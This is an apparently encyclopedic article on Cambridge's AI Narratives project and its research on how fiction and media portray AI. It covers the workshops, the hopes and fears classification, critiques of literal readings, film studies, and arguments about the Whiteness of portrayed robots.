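# The Cambridge AI Narratives Project: How Stories Shape Perceptions of AI, and Whether the Research Changed How AI Risk Is Discussed

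## The project, its origins and its central claim

The AI Narratives project was a study of the stories people tell about artificial intelligence (AI) in novels, films, newspapers, advertisements and scientists' public talks. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI), a research centre at the University of Cambridge, ran it with the Royal Society, the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. Between May 2017 and May 2018 they held four workshops for more than 150 researchers, journalists, officials and artists. The team published its conclusions in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* in November 2018. Its central claim was that stories about intelligent machines affect how researchers develop AI, how the public receives it and how governments regulate it. A second phase, Global AI Narratives, extended the work beyond the English-speaking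 West.

### AI risk becomes a public subject

CFI grew out of concern about AI risk, the possibility that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, granted Cambridge £10 million over ten years to set up the centre. Staff at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge centre that studies threats to humanity's survival, had developed the proposal. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, CSER's executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), said that CFI would keep the long-term safety of AI at its core but take a broader view than CSER, which focused on catastrophe. The philosopher Huw Price and the machine learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani led CFI from Cambridge, with Nick Bostrom at Oxford, Murray Shanahan at Imperial College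 London and Stuart Russell at Berkeley as partners. In the University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *The future of intelligence*, Price said that "we have barely begun to consider" what machine intelligence would mean.

The centre opened in October 2016. Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility* listed opening projects ranging from autonomous weapons to the value alignment problem (how to make AI pursue what people actually want), but none on stories. Price later counted ten projects, one of them on narratives, in the newsletter article *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. The researchers studying frightening stories about AI were therefore a small group in a centre that also housed some of the best-known people warning about AI.

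Those warnings had reached the general press in spring 2014, when Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* in The Independent. They began with the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, and warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They argued that no physical law prevents a machine from computing better than a brain, and that a machine cleverer than its makers could go on improving its own design. In their view, the effects of AI depend in the short term on who controls it and in the long term on whether it can be controlled at all. Three of the four sat on CSER's advisory board, as the University of Cambridge (2014) noted when it publicised the article.

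Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year, and *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed its account of the dangers future AI may pose to civilisation. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, held a conference on the subject in Puerto Rico, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants.

British newspapers often illustrated such arguments with the Terminator, the killer robot of the 1984 film and its sequels. According to the Royal Society's 2018 report, many print and online outlets favoured its picture for discussions of AI safety. The team explained this largely in economic terms. Newspapers that had lost income to digital competitors wanted familiar, sensational headlines and images, and staff on tight deadlines took them from a stock set. Film studios prefer to back films that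 resemble earlier successes, which helped keep the Terminator on screen for 35 years. AI is also hard to photograph because there is little to show beyond screens, as the Reuters Institute's *What’s wrong with the robots?* describes.

When the sixth Terminator film appeared in 2019, BBC News' *Why Terminator* reported that outlets had repeatedly illustrated stories about fairly incremental advances with stills from the series. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson told the BBC that she skips over such pictures as she would adverts, and her colleague Neil Lawrence said he takes them for clickbait. The BBC article also had a killer robot photo, and ended with the question of whether readers would have clicked without one. It gave no count of such images. The Cambridge team had no figures for how often the Terminator appeared either, and recommended a study of ten years of media coverage to find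 out how common such images were.

### From a public dialogue to four workshops

The project grew directly out of a public dialogue on machine learning, in which computers learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. In 2016 and 2017 the Royal Society and the polling company Ipsos MORI brought AI researchers and members of the public together to discuss near-term uses in health and social care, marketing and policing. The Society's machine learning report, published on 25 April 2017, included what Robohub's *Machine learning requires careful stewardship says Royal Society* (2017) described as the first evidence of British public opinion on the technology. Only 9% of those surveyed recognised the term, according to DataEthics' *9% of surveyed Brits recognized the term ‘machine learning’*, but the public's concerns included physical harm, the replacement of workers and a more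 impersonal life.

The team traced the project to "questions emerging" from that dialogue and from the Society's work with the British Academy on data governance, but did not list the questions. One was probably where people who have never heard of machine learning get their fears of it.

The first workshop took place three weeks later, on 16 May 2017, and covered which stories about intelligent machines are most common and where they come from. The speakers, most of them from the humanities, included the literary scholars Patrick Parrinder and Will Slocombe, the historian of medieval automata Elly Truitt, and Gabriel Recchia, who studies cultural narratives by computer. Speakers traced these stories from the golden servants that the god Hephaestus makes in the *Iliad* through Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the origin of the word "robot". One presentation used a dataset of more than 100,000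 film subtitles to identify control, or the loss of it, as a recurring theme in films about AI. The public dialogue had revealed the same concern. The match suggests a link, but it doesn't show whether films taught people to worry about control or screenwriters picked a worry that people already had.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the organisers turned to earlier technologies and invited scientists who had lived through public rows about their own fields: Steven Cowley on nuclear energy, David Baulcombe on genetically modified (GM) crops, and the climate researchers Tamsin Edwards and Theodore Shepherd. Nuclear power was the best-known case of over-promising. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting the line decades later. Some participants said fear had also done some good by pushing the nuclear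 industry to build safety into its culture. The argument over GM crops turned into one about corporate power and globalisation, which drew attention away from the risks and benefits of the plants. Climate change showed how a threat spread over decades can leave people feeling powerless or uninterested. These accounts are the recollections of people who took part. They make it plausible that stories affected policy, but there is no way to test how events would have differed without those stories.

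CFI held the third workshop, "AI myth and reality", as part of its annual conference on 13 and 14 July 2017. Engineers now joined the speakers, among them Stuart Russell, Shanahan (by then also at Google DeepMind), Neil Lawrence (then at Sheffield and Amazon) and the roboticists Alan Winfield and Sabine Hauert. Cassian Harrison of the television channel BBC4 and Ben Russell of the Science Museum also spoke, as did Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard, who was working with Sarah Dillon on a study of what AI researchers read. They discussed how far portrayals of AI had drifted from what the machines could do, and whether stories shape the technology itself.

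The last workshop, "How do we talk about AI?", took place on 3 May 2018, almost a year after the previous one. It was for people who talk about AI in their work, and the speakers included Kenneth Cukier of *The Economist*, Sally Davies of the magazine *Aeon*, David Chikwe and Emma Reeves of the BBC, the graphic artist Sydney Padua, Tabitha Goldstaub of the AI advice company CognitionX, and Gila Sacks from the government department then responsible for digital policy. They discussed the findings of the earlier meetings and how academic research might influence public debate and policy.

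### Team, funders and later work

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) credits seven people with the report. Three worked at the Royal Society: Claire Craig, its chief science policy officer, and the policy advisers Jessica Montgomery and Lindsay Taylor. The other four were at Cambridge: Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director; Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar who led the programme; Kanta Dihal, the postdoctoral researcher who coordinated it; and Beth Singler, a research fellow in AI at Homerton College. Four academics reviewed the text before publication, and two of them had links to the project. Ghahramani, by then chief scientist at Uber, had been CFI's deputy director at its founding, and the sociologist Amanda Rees had spoken at the fourth workshop.

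CFI's Leverhulme grant paid for Cave, Dihal and Dillon, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for Singler. Cambridge listed the later funding in its entry on the project in the *Impact case study database* of the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), the national assessment of British university research. Global AI Narratives received about £175,000 each from Templeton and DeepMind Ethics & Society, part of Google's AI company, so a leading AI developer funded a good share of the research into how the world imagines AI. Boeing gave a further £92,000 for a study of how people picture self-flying aircraft.

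In 2019 Cave and Dihal published a classification of the hopes and fears in stories about AI and, with Kate Coughlan, a survey of public responses to them. Oxford University Press published *AI Narratives*, a history by the team, in 2020. Dihal then led a project on the pictures that accompany news about AI, and LSE's *We need better AI imagery for better science communication* (2022) invited researchers to contribute to it. Better Images of AI (2023), a campaign for less misleading stock pictures, published a guide presenting the results of a year of discussions with over 100 experts. Global AI Narratives ran from 2018 to 2022 and ended in a 25-chapter book, *Imagining AI*. The *New book* announcement from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) also recorded Dihal's move to Imperial College London. *International AI Narratives Research* (Stone, 2024) presented a year-long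 study with CFI of the metaphors that politicians, companies and campaigners use for AI.

The Royal Society has since archived its *AI narratives* page. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) is now one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, along with CSER. The institute's *Our Research* page describes CFI's interests, from algorithmic transparency to automated warfare, without mentioning narratives. Researchers still study the subject in smaller projects. *Rethinking Desirable AI*, an undated list by researchers with CFI links, includes Tomasz Hollanek's resources to help journalists avoid "problematic AI narratives", Kerry McInerney's work on anti-Asian racism in talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China, and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska's comparison of how different cultures imagine immortality through AI. CFI also scheduled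 a seminar series on cross-cultural approaches to desirable AI for October 2025 to January 2026, according to its *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* page.

### The causal claim

The project team followed the literary theorist Mieke Bal in defining narrative as an "ensemble of texts, images, spectacles, events and cultural artefacts that 'tell a story'". They counted as an AI narrative any such portrayal of a machine to which someone ascribes intelligence, including robots, androids and cyborgs. This covers fiction, press coverage and science communication. If nearly all public talk about AI is narrative, it is hardly controversial that narratives influence what people think of AI. The claim becomes interesting and testable only when it concerns particular stories, such as that of the robot that turns on its makers.

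The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence sums up what stories affect as the "research, reception and regulation" of AI. Spelled out, the claim is a chain with two steps:

stories → the beliefs of the public, researchers and policymakers → the reception, research and regulation of AI

According to the Royal Society's 2018 report, most of the public know little about the science of AI, so they base their expectations on the applications they have used and the stories they have encountered. In the report's account, utopian stories lead them to expect too much, and their disappointment then damages confidence in the whole field. Frightening stories may put people off useful technology or draw debate away from harms AI is already causing.

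Stories inspire some people to enter AI research and may discourage others, and hype can pull funding towards whatever is prominent in current stories. Stories may also influence policymakers, either because they believe the stories themselves or because their voters do. Inflated hopes could then lead a government to leave an industry alone when it needs support or rules. Inflated fears could lead to rules that stifle the industry, or waste officials' time on dangers that need no regulation.

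Each link needs its own evidence. A survey could show that films frighten viewers without showing that legislators act on that fear. Influence can also go in the other direction, since editors choose the Terminator partly because readers already recognise it.

The team varied in how strongly they put the claim. In December 2017, while the workshops were still under way, Susannah Odell, a policy adviser at the Royal Society, wrote that narratives "can affect the course of technology development and uptake in subtle ways". A year later, the summary of the 2018 report stated without qualification that fictional and non-fictional narratives "have real world effects". The team's work between the two statements was mostly discussion. The report is a write-up of the workshops, and the team warned that it was not "a systematic review or synthesis" of the research. They also called for a large survey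 of science fiction's influence on AI researchers and for case studies of individual scientists, which suggests that much of the evidence for the claim was still missing.

*Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the Royal Society's notice announcing the report, nevertheless described the consequences for research, funding and regulation as significant and called for more diverse portrayals of AI.

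### Four tests of influence

The organisers wanted to study how people talk about AI and also to change it. Whether they succeeded in changing it is a separate question from whether stories matter. British research assessment defines success as an "effect on, change or benefit to" society, culture, public policy and other areas of life beyond academia, according to UKRI (2023), the body that oversees public research funding. But universities write their own impact case studies and receive money when these are graded well. Four tests help to check such claims.

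The first is timing, since a change in how someone talks about AI must come after the research that supposedly caused it. In 2014, three years before the first workshop, Hawking and his co-authors told readers that an explosive advance in AI might go differently "from in the movie". A safety advocate who distinguishes AI risk from Hollywood portrayals today could have learned to do so from them.

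Explicit credit is stronger evidence. Tabitha Goldstaub chaired the AI Council, a committee of experts that advised the British government. In the REF 2021 database, Cambridge quotes her as saying that the creation of the council's working group on narratives was "directly influenced by my engagement with the AI Narratives project". Her statement is specific and she was in a position to know, although Cambridge used it to support its own submission.

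Goldstaub also meets the test of personal contact, having spoken at the fourth workshop. Contact shows that ideas could have passed between people, but not who influenced whom. Stuart Russell, for example, spoke at the third workshop and was a partner in CFI from the start, but he had been warning the public about AI since at least 2014, so he may have influenced the project more than it influenced him.

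The hardest test of the research's influence is to find a change of wording that other causes do not explain. Someone must have adopted a phrase or distinction characteristic of the Cambridge work when nothing else would have prompted it. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 makes this much harder to establish, because it gave ministers and campaigners everywhere a new reason to talk about AI and a new example to use. A minister who spoke of killer robots in 2017 and of chatbots in 2023 may have changed examples simply because they had used a chatbot.

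## The hopes and fears found in stories about AI

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal sorted the content of stories about AI into four hopes, each paired with a fear. Their paper, *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, drew on 300 fictional and non-fictional works, but its abstract gives no rule for how they chose them. In *Scary Robots*, a report on a UK survey that used the same eight categories, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal wrote that the categories came from English-language Western portrayals. Unless the 300 works are a representative sample, they can show that a hope or fear exists in such stories but not how common it is. Cave and Dihal claimed only to have categorised "some of the fundamental" hopes and fears.

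| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI defeats disease and ageing, so people live much longer | Inhumanity: people lose their identity and become more machine than human |
| Ease: machines do the work that people would rather not do | Obsolescence: people become redundant |
| Gratification: AI satisfies desires, from entertainment to companionship | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
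| Dominance: AI gives its owners power over others, for example through new weapons | Uprising: AI turns against the people it was meant to serve |

Cave and colleagues describe the hopes as building on one another. People want to stay alive and healthy, then to escape drudgery, then to enjoy the time this frees up, and finally to defend that pleasant life against anyone who threatens it.

Most of these ideas are older than computers. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) retells a story that began to spread after René Descartes died in 1650. In the story, Descartes lost his five-year-old daughter to scarlet fever and ordered a clockwork copy of her, which he took on a voyage to Sweden. The sailors opened its box, saw it sit up and threw it overboard. The tale is probably untrue, but it contains both the hope of overcoming death and the horror at what comes back. In E. T. A. Hoffmann's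 "The Sandman" (1816), a young man falls in love with a beautiful woman and kills himself when he finds out that she is an automaton, a plot that combines the hope of gratification with the fear of alienation.

### How a hope turns into a fear

In the 2019 classification, whether a hope or its paired fear comes about depends on whether humans keep control. A robot army gives its commanders dominance while it obeys them, but the result is an uprising if it stops obeying. Participants in the project's workshops took a similar view. According to the Royal Society, whether people saw AI as good or bad depended largely on how much they felt humans controlled it.

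But "control" covers several things. In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the director of a robot factory promises a world without poverty or the need to work. *Orga is not Mecha* (Heffernan, 2023) recounts how the few owners instead become rich and powerful, workers lose their jobs, governments use the robots as soldiers, and the world ends. The workers lose control of their lives to the factory's owners well before anyone loses control of the robots. Perfectly obedient robots would have prevented the uprising but made the workers' obsolescence worse.

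Graham (2026) observes in *Work in the Future* that losing work can also mean losing more than an income, since people often introduce themselves by their jobs. Graham begins with a passage from Frederik Pohl's *Midas World* (1983) in which forecasters, economists and politicians all expect robots to drive displaced workers to violence, but no violence follows.

Cave and Dihal not only paired hopes with fears but also argued that the hopes are themselves unstable: "The conditions required to fulfil each hope also make a dystopian future possible." In their 2018 essay, they reasoned that a perfect servant, soldier or lover would need intellect and agency, and that a machine with a mind of its own could refuse to serve. People want machines "superhuman in capacity, but subhuman in status", and those two wishes conflict. Dihal also argued in a Cambridge lecture that the qualities machines would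 need to fulfil our hopes leave them free to choose not to.

The idea that machines might choose to disobey works well for dominance and for the companion who is supposed to love its owner. It works less well for immortality, because a program that discovers drugs doesn't need a will of its own, and the danger is what long life or mechanical body parts do to the patient. It also works less well for ease, where the trouble comes from machines that do exactly what their owners want. So a fulfilled hope makes the fear possible in all four pairs, but the fear involves machines choosing to disobey in only about half of them. Neither pattern is evidence of how likely the bad outcome is. Cave and Dihal pointed out that every robot rebel has a benevolent counterpart, such as C-3PO in *Star Wars*.

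### "The Machine Stops"

E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" is a good test of the scheme because it predates computers and the word "robot". It first appeared in 1909 (the Royal Society's report gives 1928, when Forster included it in a collection). People live alone in underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine brings them food, music, medicine and conversation at the press of a button. Vashti, who lectures on music to an audience she never meets, knows thousands of people but finds being touched repellent. Her son Kuno wants to see her in person. He climbs to the surface without permission, and the Machine's repair apparatus drags him back. Over the years people come to worship the Machine, and no one still understands how all of it works. Its repair system deteriorates, the Machine stops, and the inhabitants die.

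Gratification and alienation fit the story best. The Machine meets nearly every wish, and its users can hardly bear one another's company. But Vashti still spends her days talking to people through a screen, so the Machine separates people without becoming their companion. Ease fits too, because no one has to do physical work. No one misses having a job, but the ease leads to physical and intellectual obsolescence, leaving people too weak to live on the surface and too ignorant to repair the Machine that feeds them.

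The other two pairs fit badly. The Machine gives its users medical care, but they don't live forever and some ask for euthanasia. Kuno complains that people have lost touch with their own bodies, which is close to inhumanity, but nobody has become part machine. There is also no uprising. The apparatus that seizes Kuno is enforcing the rules, and everyone dies because the Machine breaks down, not because it rebels.

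None of the four fears quite covers a machine that breaks. Humans in Forster's story lose control because they depend on a system they have stopped maintaining, so the argument about autonomous machines doesn't apply. The broader argument about unstable hopes still applies, because having one machine do everything for everyone both made life effortless and left people with no alternative when it broke.

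### Human bodies and extreme outcomes

Forster's Machine is also unusual in having no human form. The Royal Society report found a strong tendency towards embodiment, the portrayal of AI with a body, usually a human-like one, and gave three explanations. People in the West regard humans as the most intelligent animals, so they picture other intelligent beings, such as gods, angels and machines, as human. Storytellers also imagine machines doing human jobs and so give them the shape of the workers they replace. C-3PO, for instance, does the work of a translator and diplomat. Finally, film and television need bodies on the screen, and audiences easily identify with a robot played by a human actor.

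The exceptions in the report give the third explanation some support. Besides Forster's Machine, they include the mainframe computer in Robert Heinlein's novel *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and the Minds that govern society in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. All are from prose fiction, which doesn't need actors. But some films also have AIs without bodies. HAL 9000, the murderous ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, is mostly a voice, and the films in *AI in the Movies* (2024), a study of screen AI from the 1950s to 2020, include some AIs with no material existence at all.

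An AI character's human shape may matter less than its personality. *Artificial intelligence in fiction* (Hermann, 2021) cites a 2019 survey by the German Informatics Society, which asked Germans to name the best-known and most influential AIs in science fiction. The leading answers were the Terminator, R2-D2 from *Star Wars*, the talking car KITT from *Knight Rider*, Data from *Star Trek*, Agent Smith from *The Matrix* and Sonny from *I, Robot*. Two of the six look nothing like people, but all have recognisable personalities. A human-like body still gives an AI a gender and usually a race, which a voice in a computer can partly avoid.

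The Cambridge team also found that popular portrayals of AI tended to be either wildly optimistic or melodramatically pessimistic. They traced the optimism partly to the idea of AI as a master technology. On this view, if human intelligence produced everything in civilisation, more intelligence might solve any problem. Hawking and his co-authors reasoned this way in 2014 when they listed war, disease and poverty among the things AI might help to end.

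The team attributed the pessimism to the needs of storytelling, because conflict holds an audience's attention and a perfect world where nothing goes wrong makes a dull story. Film studios reinforce this pessimism because they prefer to repeat past successes. As the director Lana Wachowski put it, "Originality cannot be economically modelled". The team thought the studios' caution could also speed up change, because one unconventional hit gives them a new model to copy, and platforms such as Netflix help small productions find large audiences.

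These reasons explain gloomy fiction much better than utopian visions. If perfect worlds make dull stories, the utopias must come largely from outside fiction, and advertisers and company executives have obvious reasons to supply them. Heffernan compares the factory director in *R.U.R.* to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in 2023 of "increasing abundance". The collection mixes fiction with non-fiction, so many of the hopes in it may reflect commercial interests, while many of the fears may be there because writers needed a plot.

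### What counts of films add

The first workshop's finding that films about AI keep returning to control came from Gabriel Recchia's analysis of the Open Subtitles Corpus. Only a small part of the corpus's 100,000 or more subtitles can concern AI, since a search for "artificial intelligence" on the film website IMDb returned 735 titles in 2020, according to Kurpicz-Briki (2024), in *Threat, liberation and relationship*. Subtitles also consist mainly of dialogue, so they capture a character talking about losing control of a machine but miss much of a silent chase. Recchia's finding supports Cave and Dihal's emphasis on control, but it doesn't show that the four pairs are the right way to divide up the stories.

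Later researchers chose their films by stated criteria and counted what happens in them. Nadine Hammele's 2024 book, which Kurpicz-Briki summarises, covers Western feature films from the 1970s to the 2010s and leaves out cyborgs and alien robots. In 29 of the films, AI threatens society or individuals. The early ones emphasise its physical strength, while those from the 2010s emphasise its cunning and manipulation. Another 20 films are about relationships, and these only partly match Cave and Dihal's argument that the hope for gratification is unstable. Romances and parent-child relationships between humans and AI fail after a while, which fits the argument, but in stories of friendship the human first rejects the AI and then accepts it after they take on a mission together.

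In Hammele's remaining group of 21 films, the AI is good and humans want to imprison, reprogram or destroy it. These films have no obvious place among Cave and Dihal's categories, which describe what humans hope for and fear, because here humans are the danger. They could be classed as uprisings told from the machine's side, although viewers are supposed to want the machine to get away.

Peiro, Loup and Aroles (2025), in *The Fictional Archetypes of AI*, used software to group passages from the synopses of 113 films by vocabulary. The largest group, which they named "antagonist", made up 27% of the classified text. Its films included the *Terminator* series, and its typical words were "shoot", "gun", "door" and "truck". The next largest, "support", made up 22% and consisted mainly of *Star Wars* films in which AI fights alongside humans. These are shares of text, not of films, and because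 the method sorts by vocabulary, they partly depend on how often the synopses describe gunfights. The analysis also showed a distinction that the four pairs lack, between AI as an individual, like the Terminator, and AI as a system that runs people's lives, as in *The Matrix*. Forster's Machine is also a system of this kind.

Stat Significant, a data newsletter, used plot summaries to find that AI in films is villainous about half the time, a share that has barely changed in seventy years. It also noted that friendly AI often appears in lighter films such as *WALL-E*. *Imagining AI futures in mainstream cinema* (Valdivia Alonso, 2026) likewise linked pessimism about technology to live-action dystopias, though it covered only nine very popular films. Hostile AI is the most common type in these studies, but it never makes up much more than half of the material. The Cambridge team cited the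 prevalence of fearful stories as one reason for starting the project, and such stories are indeed prevalent in film, though only moderately.

### The 2020 book

*AI Narratives*, which Cave, Dihal and Sarah Dillon edited, added the history that a scheme of four pairs leaves out. Its first part has seven chapters, from Homer to modernism, on subjects including artificial slaves in the Renaissance, mechanical voices in the eighteenth century and Victorian fiction about machines that create. In 2018, Cave and Dihal had given a few lines to the medieval legend that scholars such as Albertus Magnus built a talking head that could answer any question, treating it as a warning against pride. In the book, Minsoo Kang and Ben Halliburton devote a whole chapter to the Albertus legend. Alongside its close readings, the book includes a chapter on Recchia's computational work.

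Brett Davidson, who works for an organisation that promotes storytelling for social change, concluded in *Humanizing Machines and Dehumanizing Humans* that stories about AI are not only about AI, but also about who people want to be and who gets to decide. If so, the stories may not be good evidence of hopes and fears about the technology itself.

### Metaphors and literal readings

Isabella Hermann, a science fiction researcher in Berlin, thinks that Cave and Dihal's approach reverses cause and effect. In her view, writers want to tell dramatic stories and so need an AI that can fall in love, suffer or seize power, rather than AI inspiring the drama. *Beware of fictional AI narratives* (Hermann, 2020), her first response to their classification, was a one-page piece in the journal that had published it, and she developed the argument a year later. In *Ex Machina* (2015), viewers have to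 know that Ava is a robot and then forget it, as the young programmer in the film does. Ava's design followed from that need and doesn't show what engineers could build.

According to Hermann, such machines usually stand for other people. The robots that a crowd tortures in Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* represent the victims of human cruelty. VIKI, the computer in *I, Robot* that decides to sacrifice some humans for the good of humanity, is a criticism of utilitarian thinking taken too far. Interpretations of HAL 9000 differ. The Conversation's *What 70 years of AI on film can tell us* (2024) treats HAL's turn against the crew as a note of caution about AI, while Hermann cites an interpretation in which HAL represents organisations that cannot admit their flaws and blame "human error" instead.

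The disagreement matters most for a recommendation in the 2019 paper, which Hermann quotes, that stories about intelligent machines should broadly reflect what the technology can do. Hermann accepts this for science communication but not for fiction. Her examples of science communication gone wrong include a documentary by Beth Singler, a member of the Cambridge project team. *Ghost in the Machine* (2019), in which CFI was a partner, combines interviews about machine consciousness with a fictional plot in which a child actor plays an AI that tries to trick a researcher into letting it out. Hermann argues that a dramatic film needs a human actor for such a part, but that using one in a documentary only suggests that AI has a mind of its own.

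Hermann is right that one cannot infer a fear of robot revolt just because robots revolt in films, since a screenwriter may only have needed a villain. But a story can be about people and technology at once. Heffernan, who opposes literal readings even more strongly, treats *R.U.R.* as an attack on automation and the pursuit of profit, which makes it a play about technology but not a forecast. Some researchers also find forecasts in fiction useful if they choose the fiction carefully. For *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence* (2023), Hudson, Finn and Wylie interviewed experts and led an analysis of almost 100 recent works to find themes for AI policy more realistic than the killer robot.

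Heffernan argues that the classification itself loses the history of stories by grouping those from different times and places under general headings, and that it ignores the difference between fiction and non-fiction by combining them. The 2020 book partly answers the first complaint. The second is harder to answer, because a company's prediction of household robots within five years can turn out to be wrong in a way that a novelist's depiction of them cannot.

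More broadly, Heffernan criticizes the belief that superintelligent machines could endanger humanity, which she traces to a misread satire. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a society fears that machines will evolve and take over, so it destroys everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler said he was showing how a plausible analogy can mislead. Yet in 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that we should expect machines to take control "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Heffernan traces the idea from Turing through his colleague Irving John Good to the AI researchers and executives who warned of extinction in May 2023. She regards their fear as a way of avoiding responsibility for the damage their industry does to society and the environment.

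The quotation shows that Turing had Butler's novel in mind, but he may have had other grounds too. In the same passage he argued that thinking machines would not die and could improve one another through conversation, and a reader can judge those points without having heard of Butler. An idea that first appeared in a satire can still be correct, so Heffernan's history alone cannot show that the danger is imaginary. If she is right about Turing, she has also found a case of a story influencing a scientist, which the Cambridge team said happens.

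The team's best reply to both critics is that audiences may take a story literally whatever its author meant. Dihal agrees with Hermann about what fiction is for. She called Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics "a storytelling device" in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, and said it was "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report had referred to them. Kidd (2023) noted in a doctoral thesis on the subject that film and television are among the main places where the public comes across AI. Hermann disputes little of this. Her 2021 warning that literal readings might mislead the public and policymakers assumes that some people do read the stories literally. Her *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia* (2024) discussed how archetypes from popular culture shape the general perception of AI.

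That reply shifts the argument from the stories to their audiences. One viewer of *I, Robot* may come out worried about robots, while another thinks about governments that sacrifice citizens for the common good. Cave and Dihal's classification would put the film under the same heading whichever way a viewer reacted.

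## Whose stories are told: race, gender and region

Classifying stories by plot leaves out who wrote them and who appears in them. Participants in the project's workshops discussed unfairness in both as "narrative injustice", and the Royal Society distinguished three forms of it. Some groups, including women and people of colour, have written few of the best-known stories about AI, they are seldom the main characters, and the stories may repeat stereotypes about them.

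Most of the team's examples showed stereotypes. In *Ex Machina*, the man who judges whether a female robot thinks like a person is not an expert, and her maker picked him because he would find her attractive. In an advert for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, a mother sets up the device to advise the father before she leaves him alone with their child. The team contrasted these with Lynn Hershman Leeson's film *Conceiving Ada* (1997), in which the AI researcher is a woman and the AI takes the form of a dog and a bird. They thought such films were rare partly because people outside privileged groups find it harder to get training, money and a large audience.

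The Cambridge researchers' argument about race depends heavily on judging whether pictures repeat stereotypes. This takes interpretation, unlike counting the directors and main characters in a list of films.

### Why the robots are white

Cave and Dihal (2020), in *The Whiteness of AI*, argued that people in the English-speaking West mostly picture intelligent machines as white, in both colour and ethnicity. Robots tend to have white casings, and the more human they look, the more European their features are.

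Cave and Dihal looked at four kinds of portrayal, starting with real humanoid robots. Common research models such as Nao and Pepper are white, and Sophia, a talking robot that Saudi Arabia made a citizen in 2017, has a White woman's face. Chatbots and voice assistants have no face, but they have a way of speaking. Cave and Dihal repeat a story from Ruha Benjamin, a scholar of race and technology, about a man who worked on English dialects for Apple's assistant, Siri. When he asked about African American English, his boss answered that Apple products were "for the premium market".

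To survey stock pictures, Cave and Dihal ran two Google image searches in April 2020, using a browser that hid their location and search history. Searching for "artificial intelligence" brought up many abstract brains and circuits, along with two pictures of White people's hands and two of white robots. Adding "robot" brought up many more white machines. In film and television, White actors play the Terminator, RoboCop, Ava and the artificial humans of *Blade Runner*, and voice HAL 9000 and Samantha, the operating system in *Her*. The exceptions they found were recent series with large casts of androids, such as *Westworld* and *Humans*.

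These examples make the pattern easy to believe, but they are not a systematic count, and White actors have also played most of the human leads in Hollywood films. Showing that robots are a special case would require comparing them with the human characters in the same films.

The best evidence in the paper comes from other researchers' experiments. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues coloured pictures of the robot Nao to match the skin of White and Black people in stock photographs, then asked participants what race the robot was. Between 53% and 70% named the race matching the colour, and only 7% to 20% chose "does not apply". Another team collected online comments on videos of three female androids. The Black and Asian androids each attracted more than twice as many dehumanising comments as the White one. Two other studies used a video game in which players must shoot only armed targets.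 In earlier research with the game, players had shot armed Black men more quickly than armed White men. Players in the two studies showed a similar bias against robots coloured to look Black.

So people do see race in robots and treat them accordingly. But Bartneck's team used robots in skin colours, and wrote only that robots in ordinary white plastic are "presumably White". White plastic may not suggest race at all, since household appliances such as washing machines are white too.

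Cave and Dihal offered three explanations. The simplest is that White designers and film-makers think of themselves as just people, so they make human-looking machines White. Cave and Dihal thought this couldn't be the whole story, because the same industries have often imagined aliens as non-White. Ming the Merciless, the villain of *Flash Gordon*, is an East Asian caricature, and critics saw a West Indian one in Jar Jar Binks of *Star Wars*. These examples show that White creators could have chosen differently, but not how often they do, and some aliens, such as Superman, are White.

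Their main explanation is that people expect AI to have qualities they associate with White people. For centuries Europeans ranked races by intelligence and used the ranking to justify colonial rule, and universities and professions kept people of colour out. People in a culture with that history, they argue, will imagine a machine as White if it is clever, does a lawyer's job or could conquer humanity. The history is well documented, and they cite studies in which people still unconsciously associate intelligence with race. The link they draw between this history and the colour of robots is an interpretation. An experiment could test it by asking people to describe a brilliant robot and a stupid one, and comparing the race they give to each.

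Cave and Dihal's last explanation is that White machines let White people imagine an ideal future with no people of colour in it, even as servants. Working-class women of colour do much of the cleaning and caring that gives wealthier people their leisure, and household robots would provide the same leisure without them. Cave and Dihal called this explanation a hypothesis, and it is the most speculative part of the paper.

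It also makes the theory hard to refute. If powerful machines are White because people associate power with Whiteness, and servant machines are White because the fantasy gets rid of non-White servants, then every White robot fits the theory. In *Ex Machina*, however, Ava, who outwits everyone, is White, while Kyoko, the silent robot who serves the food, looks East Asian. This fits the idea that people link intelligence with Whiteness, but not the idea that they want servants of colour out of sight.

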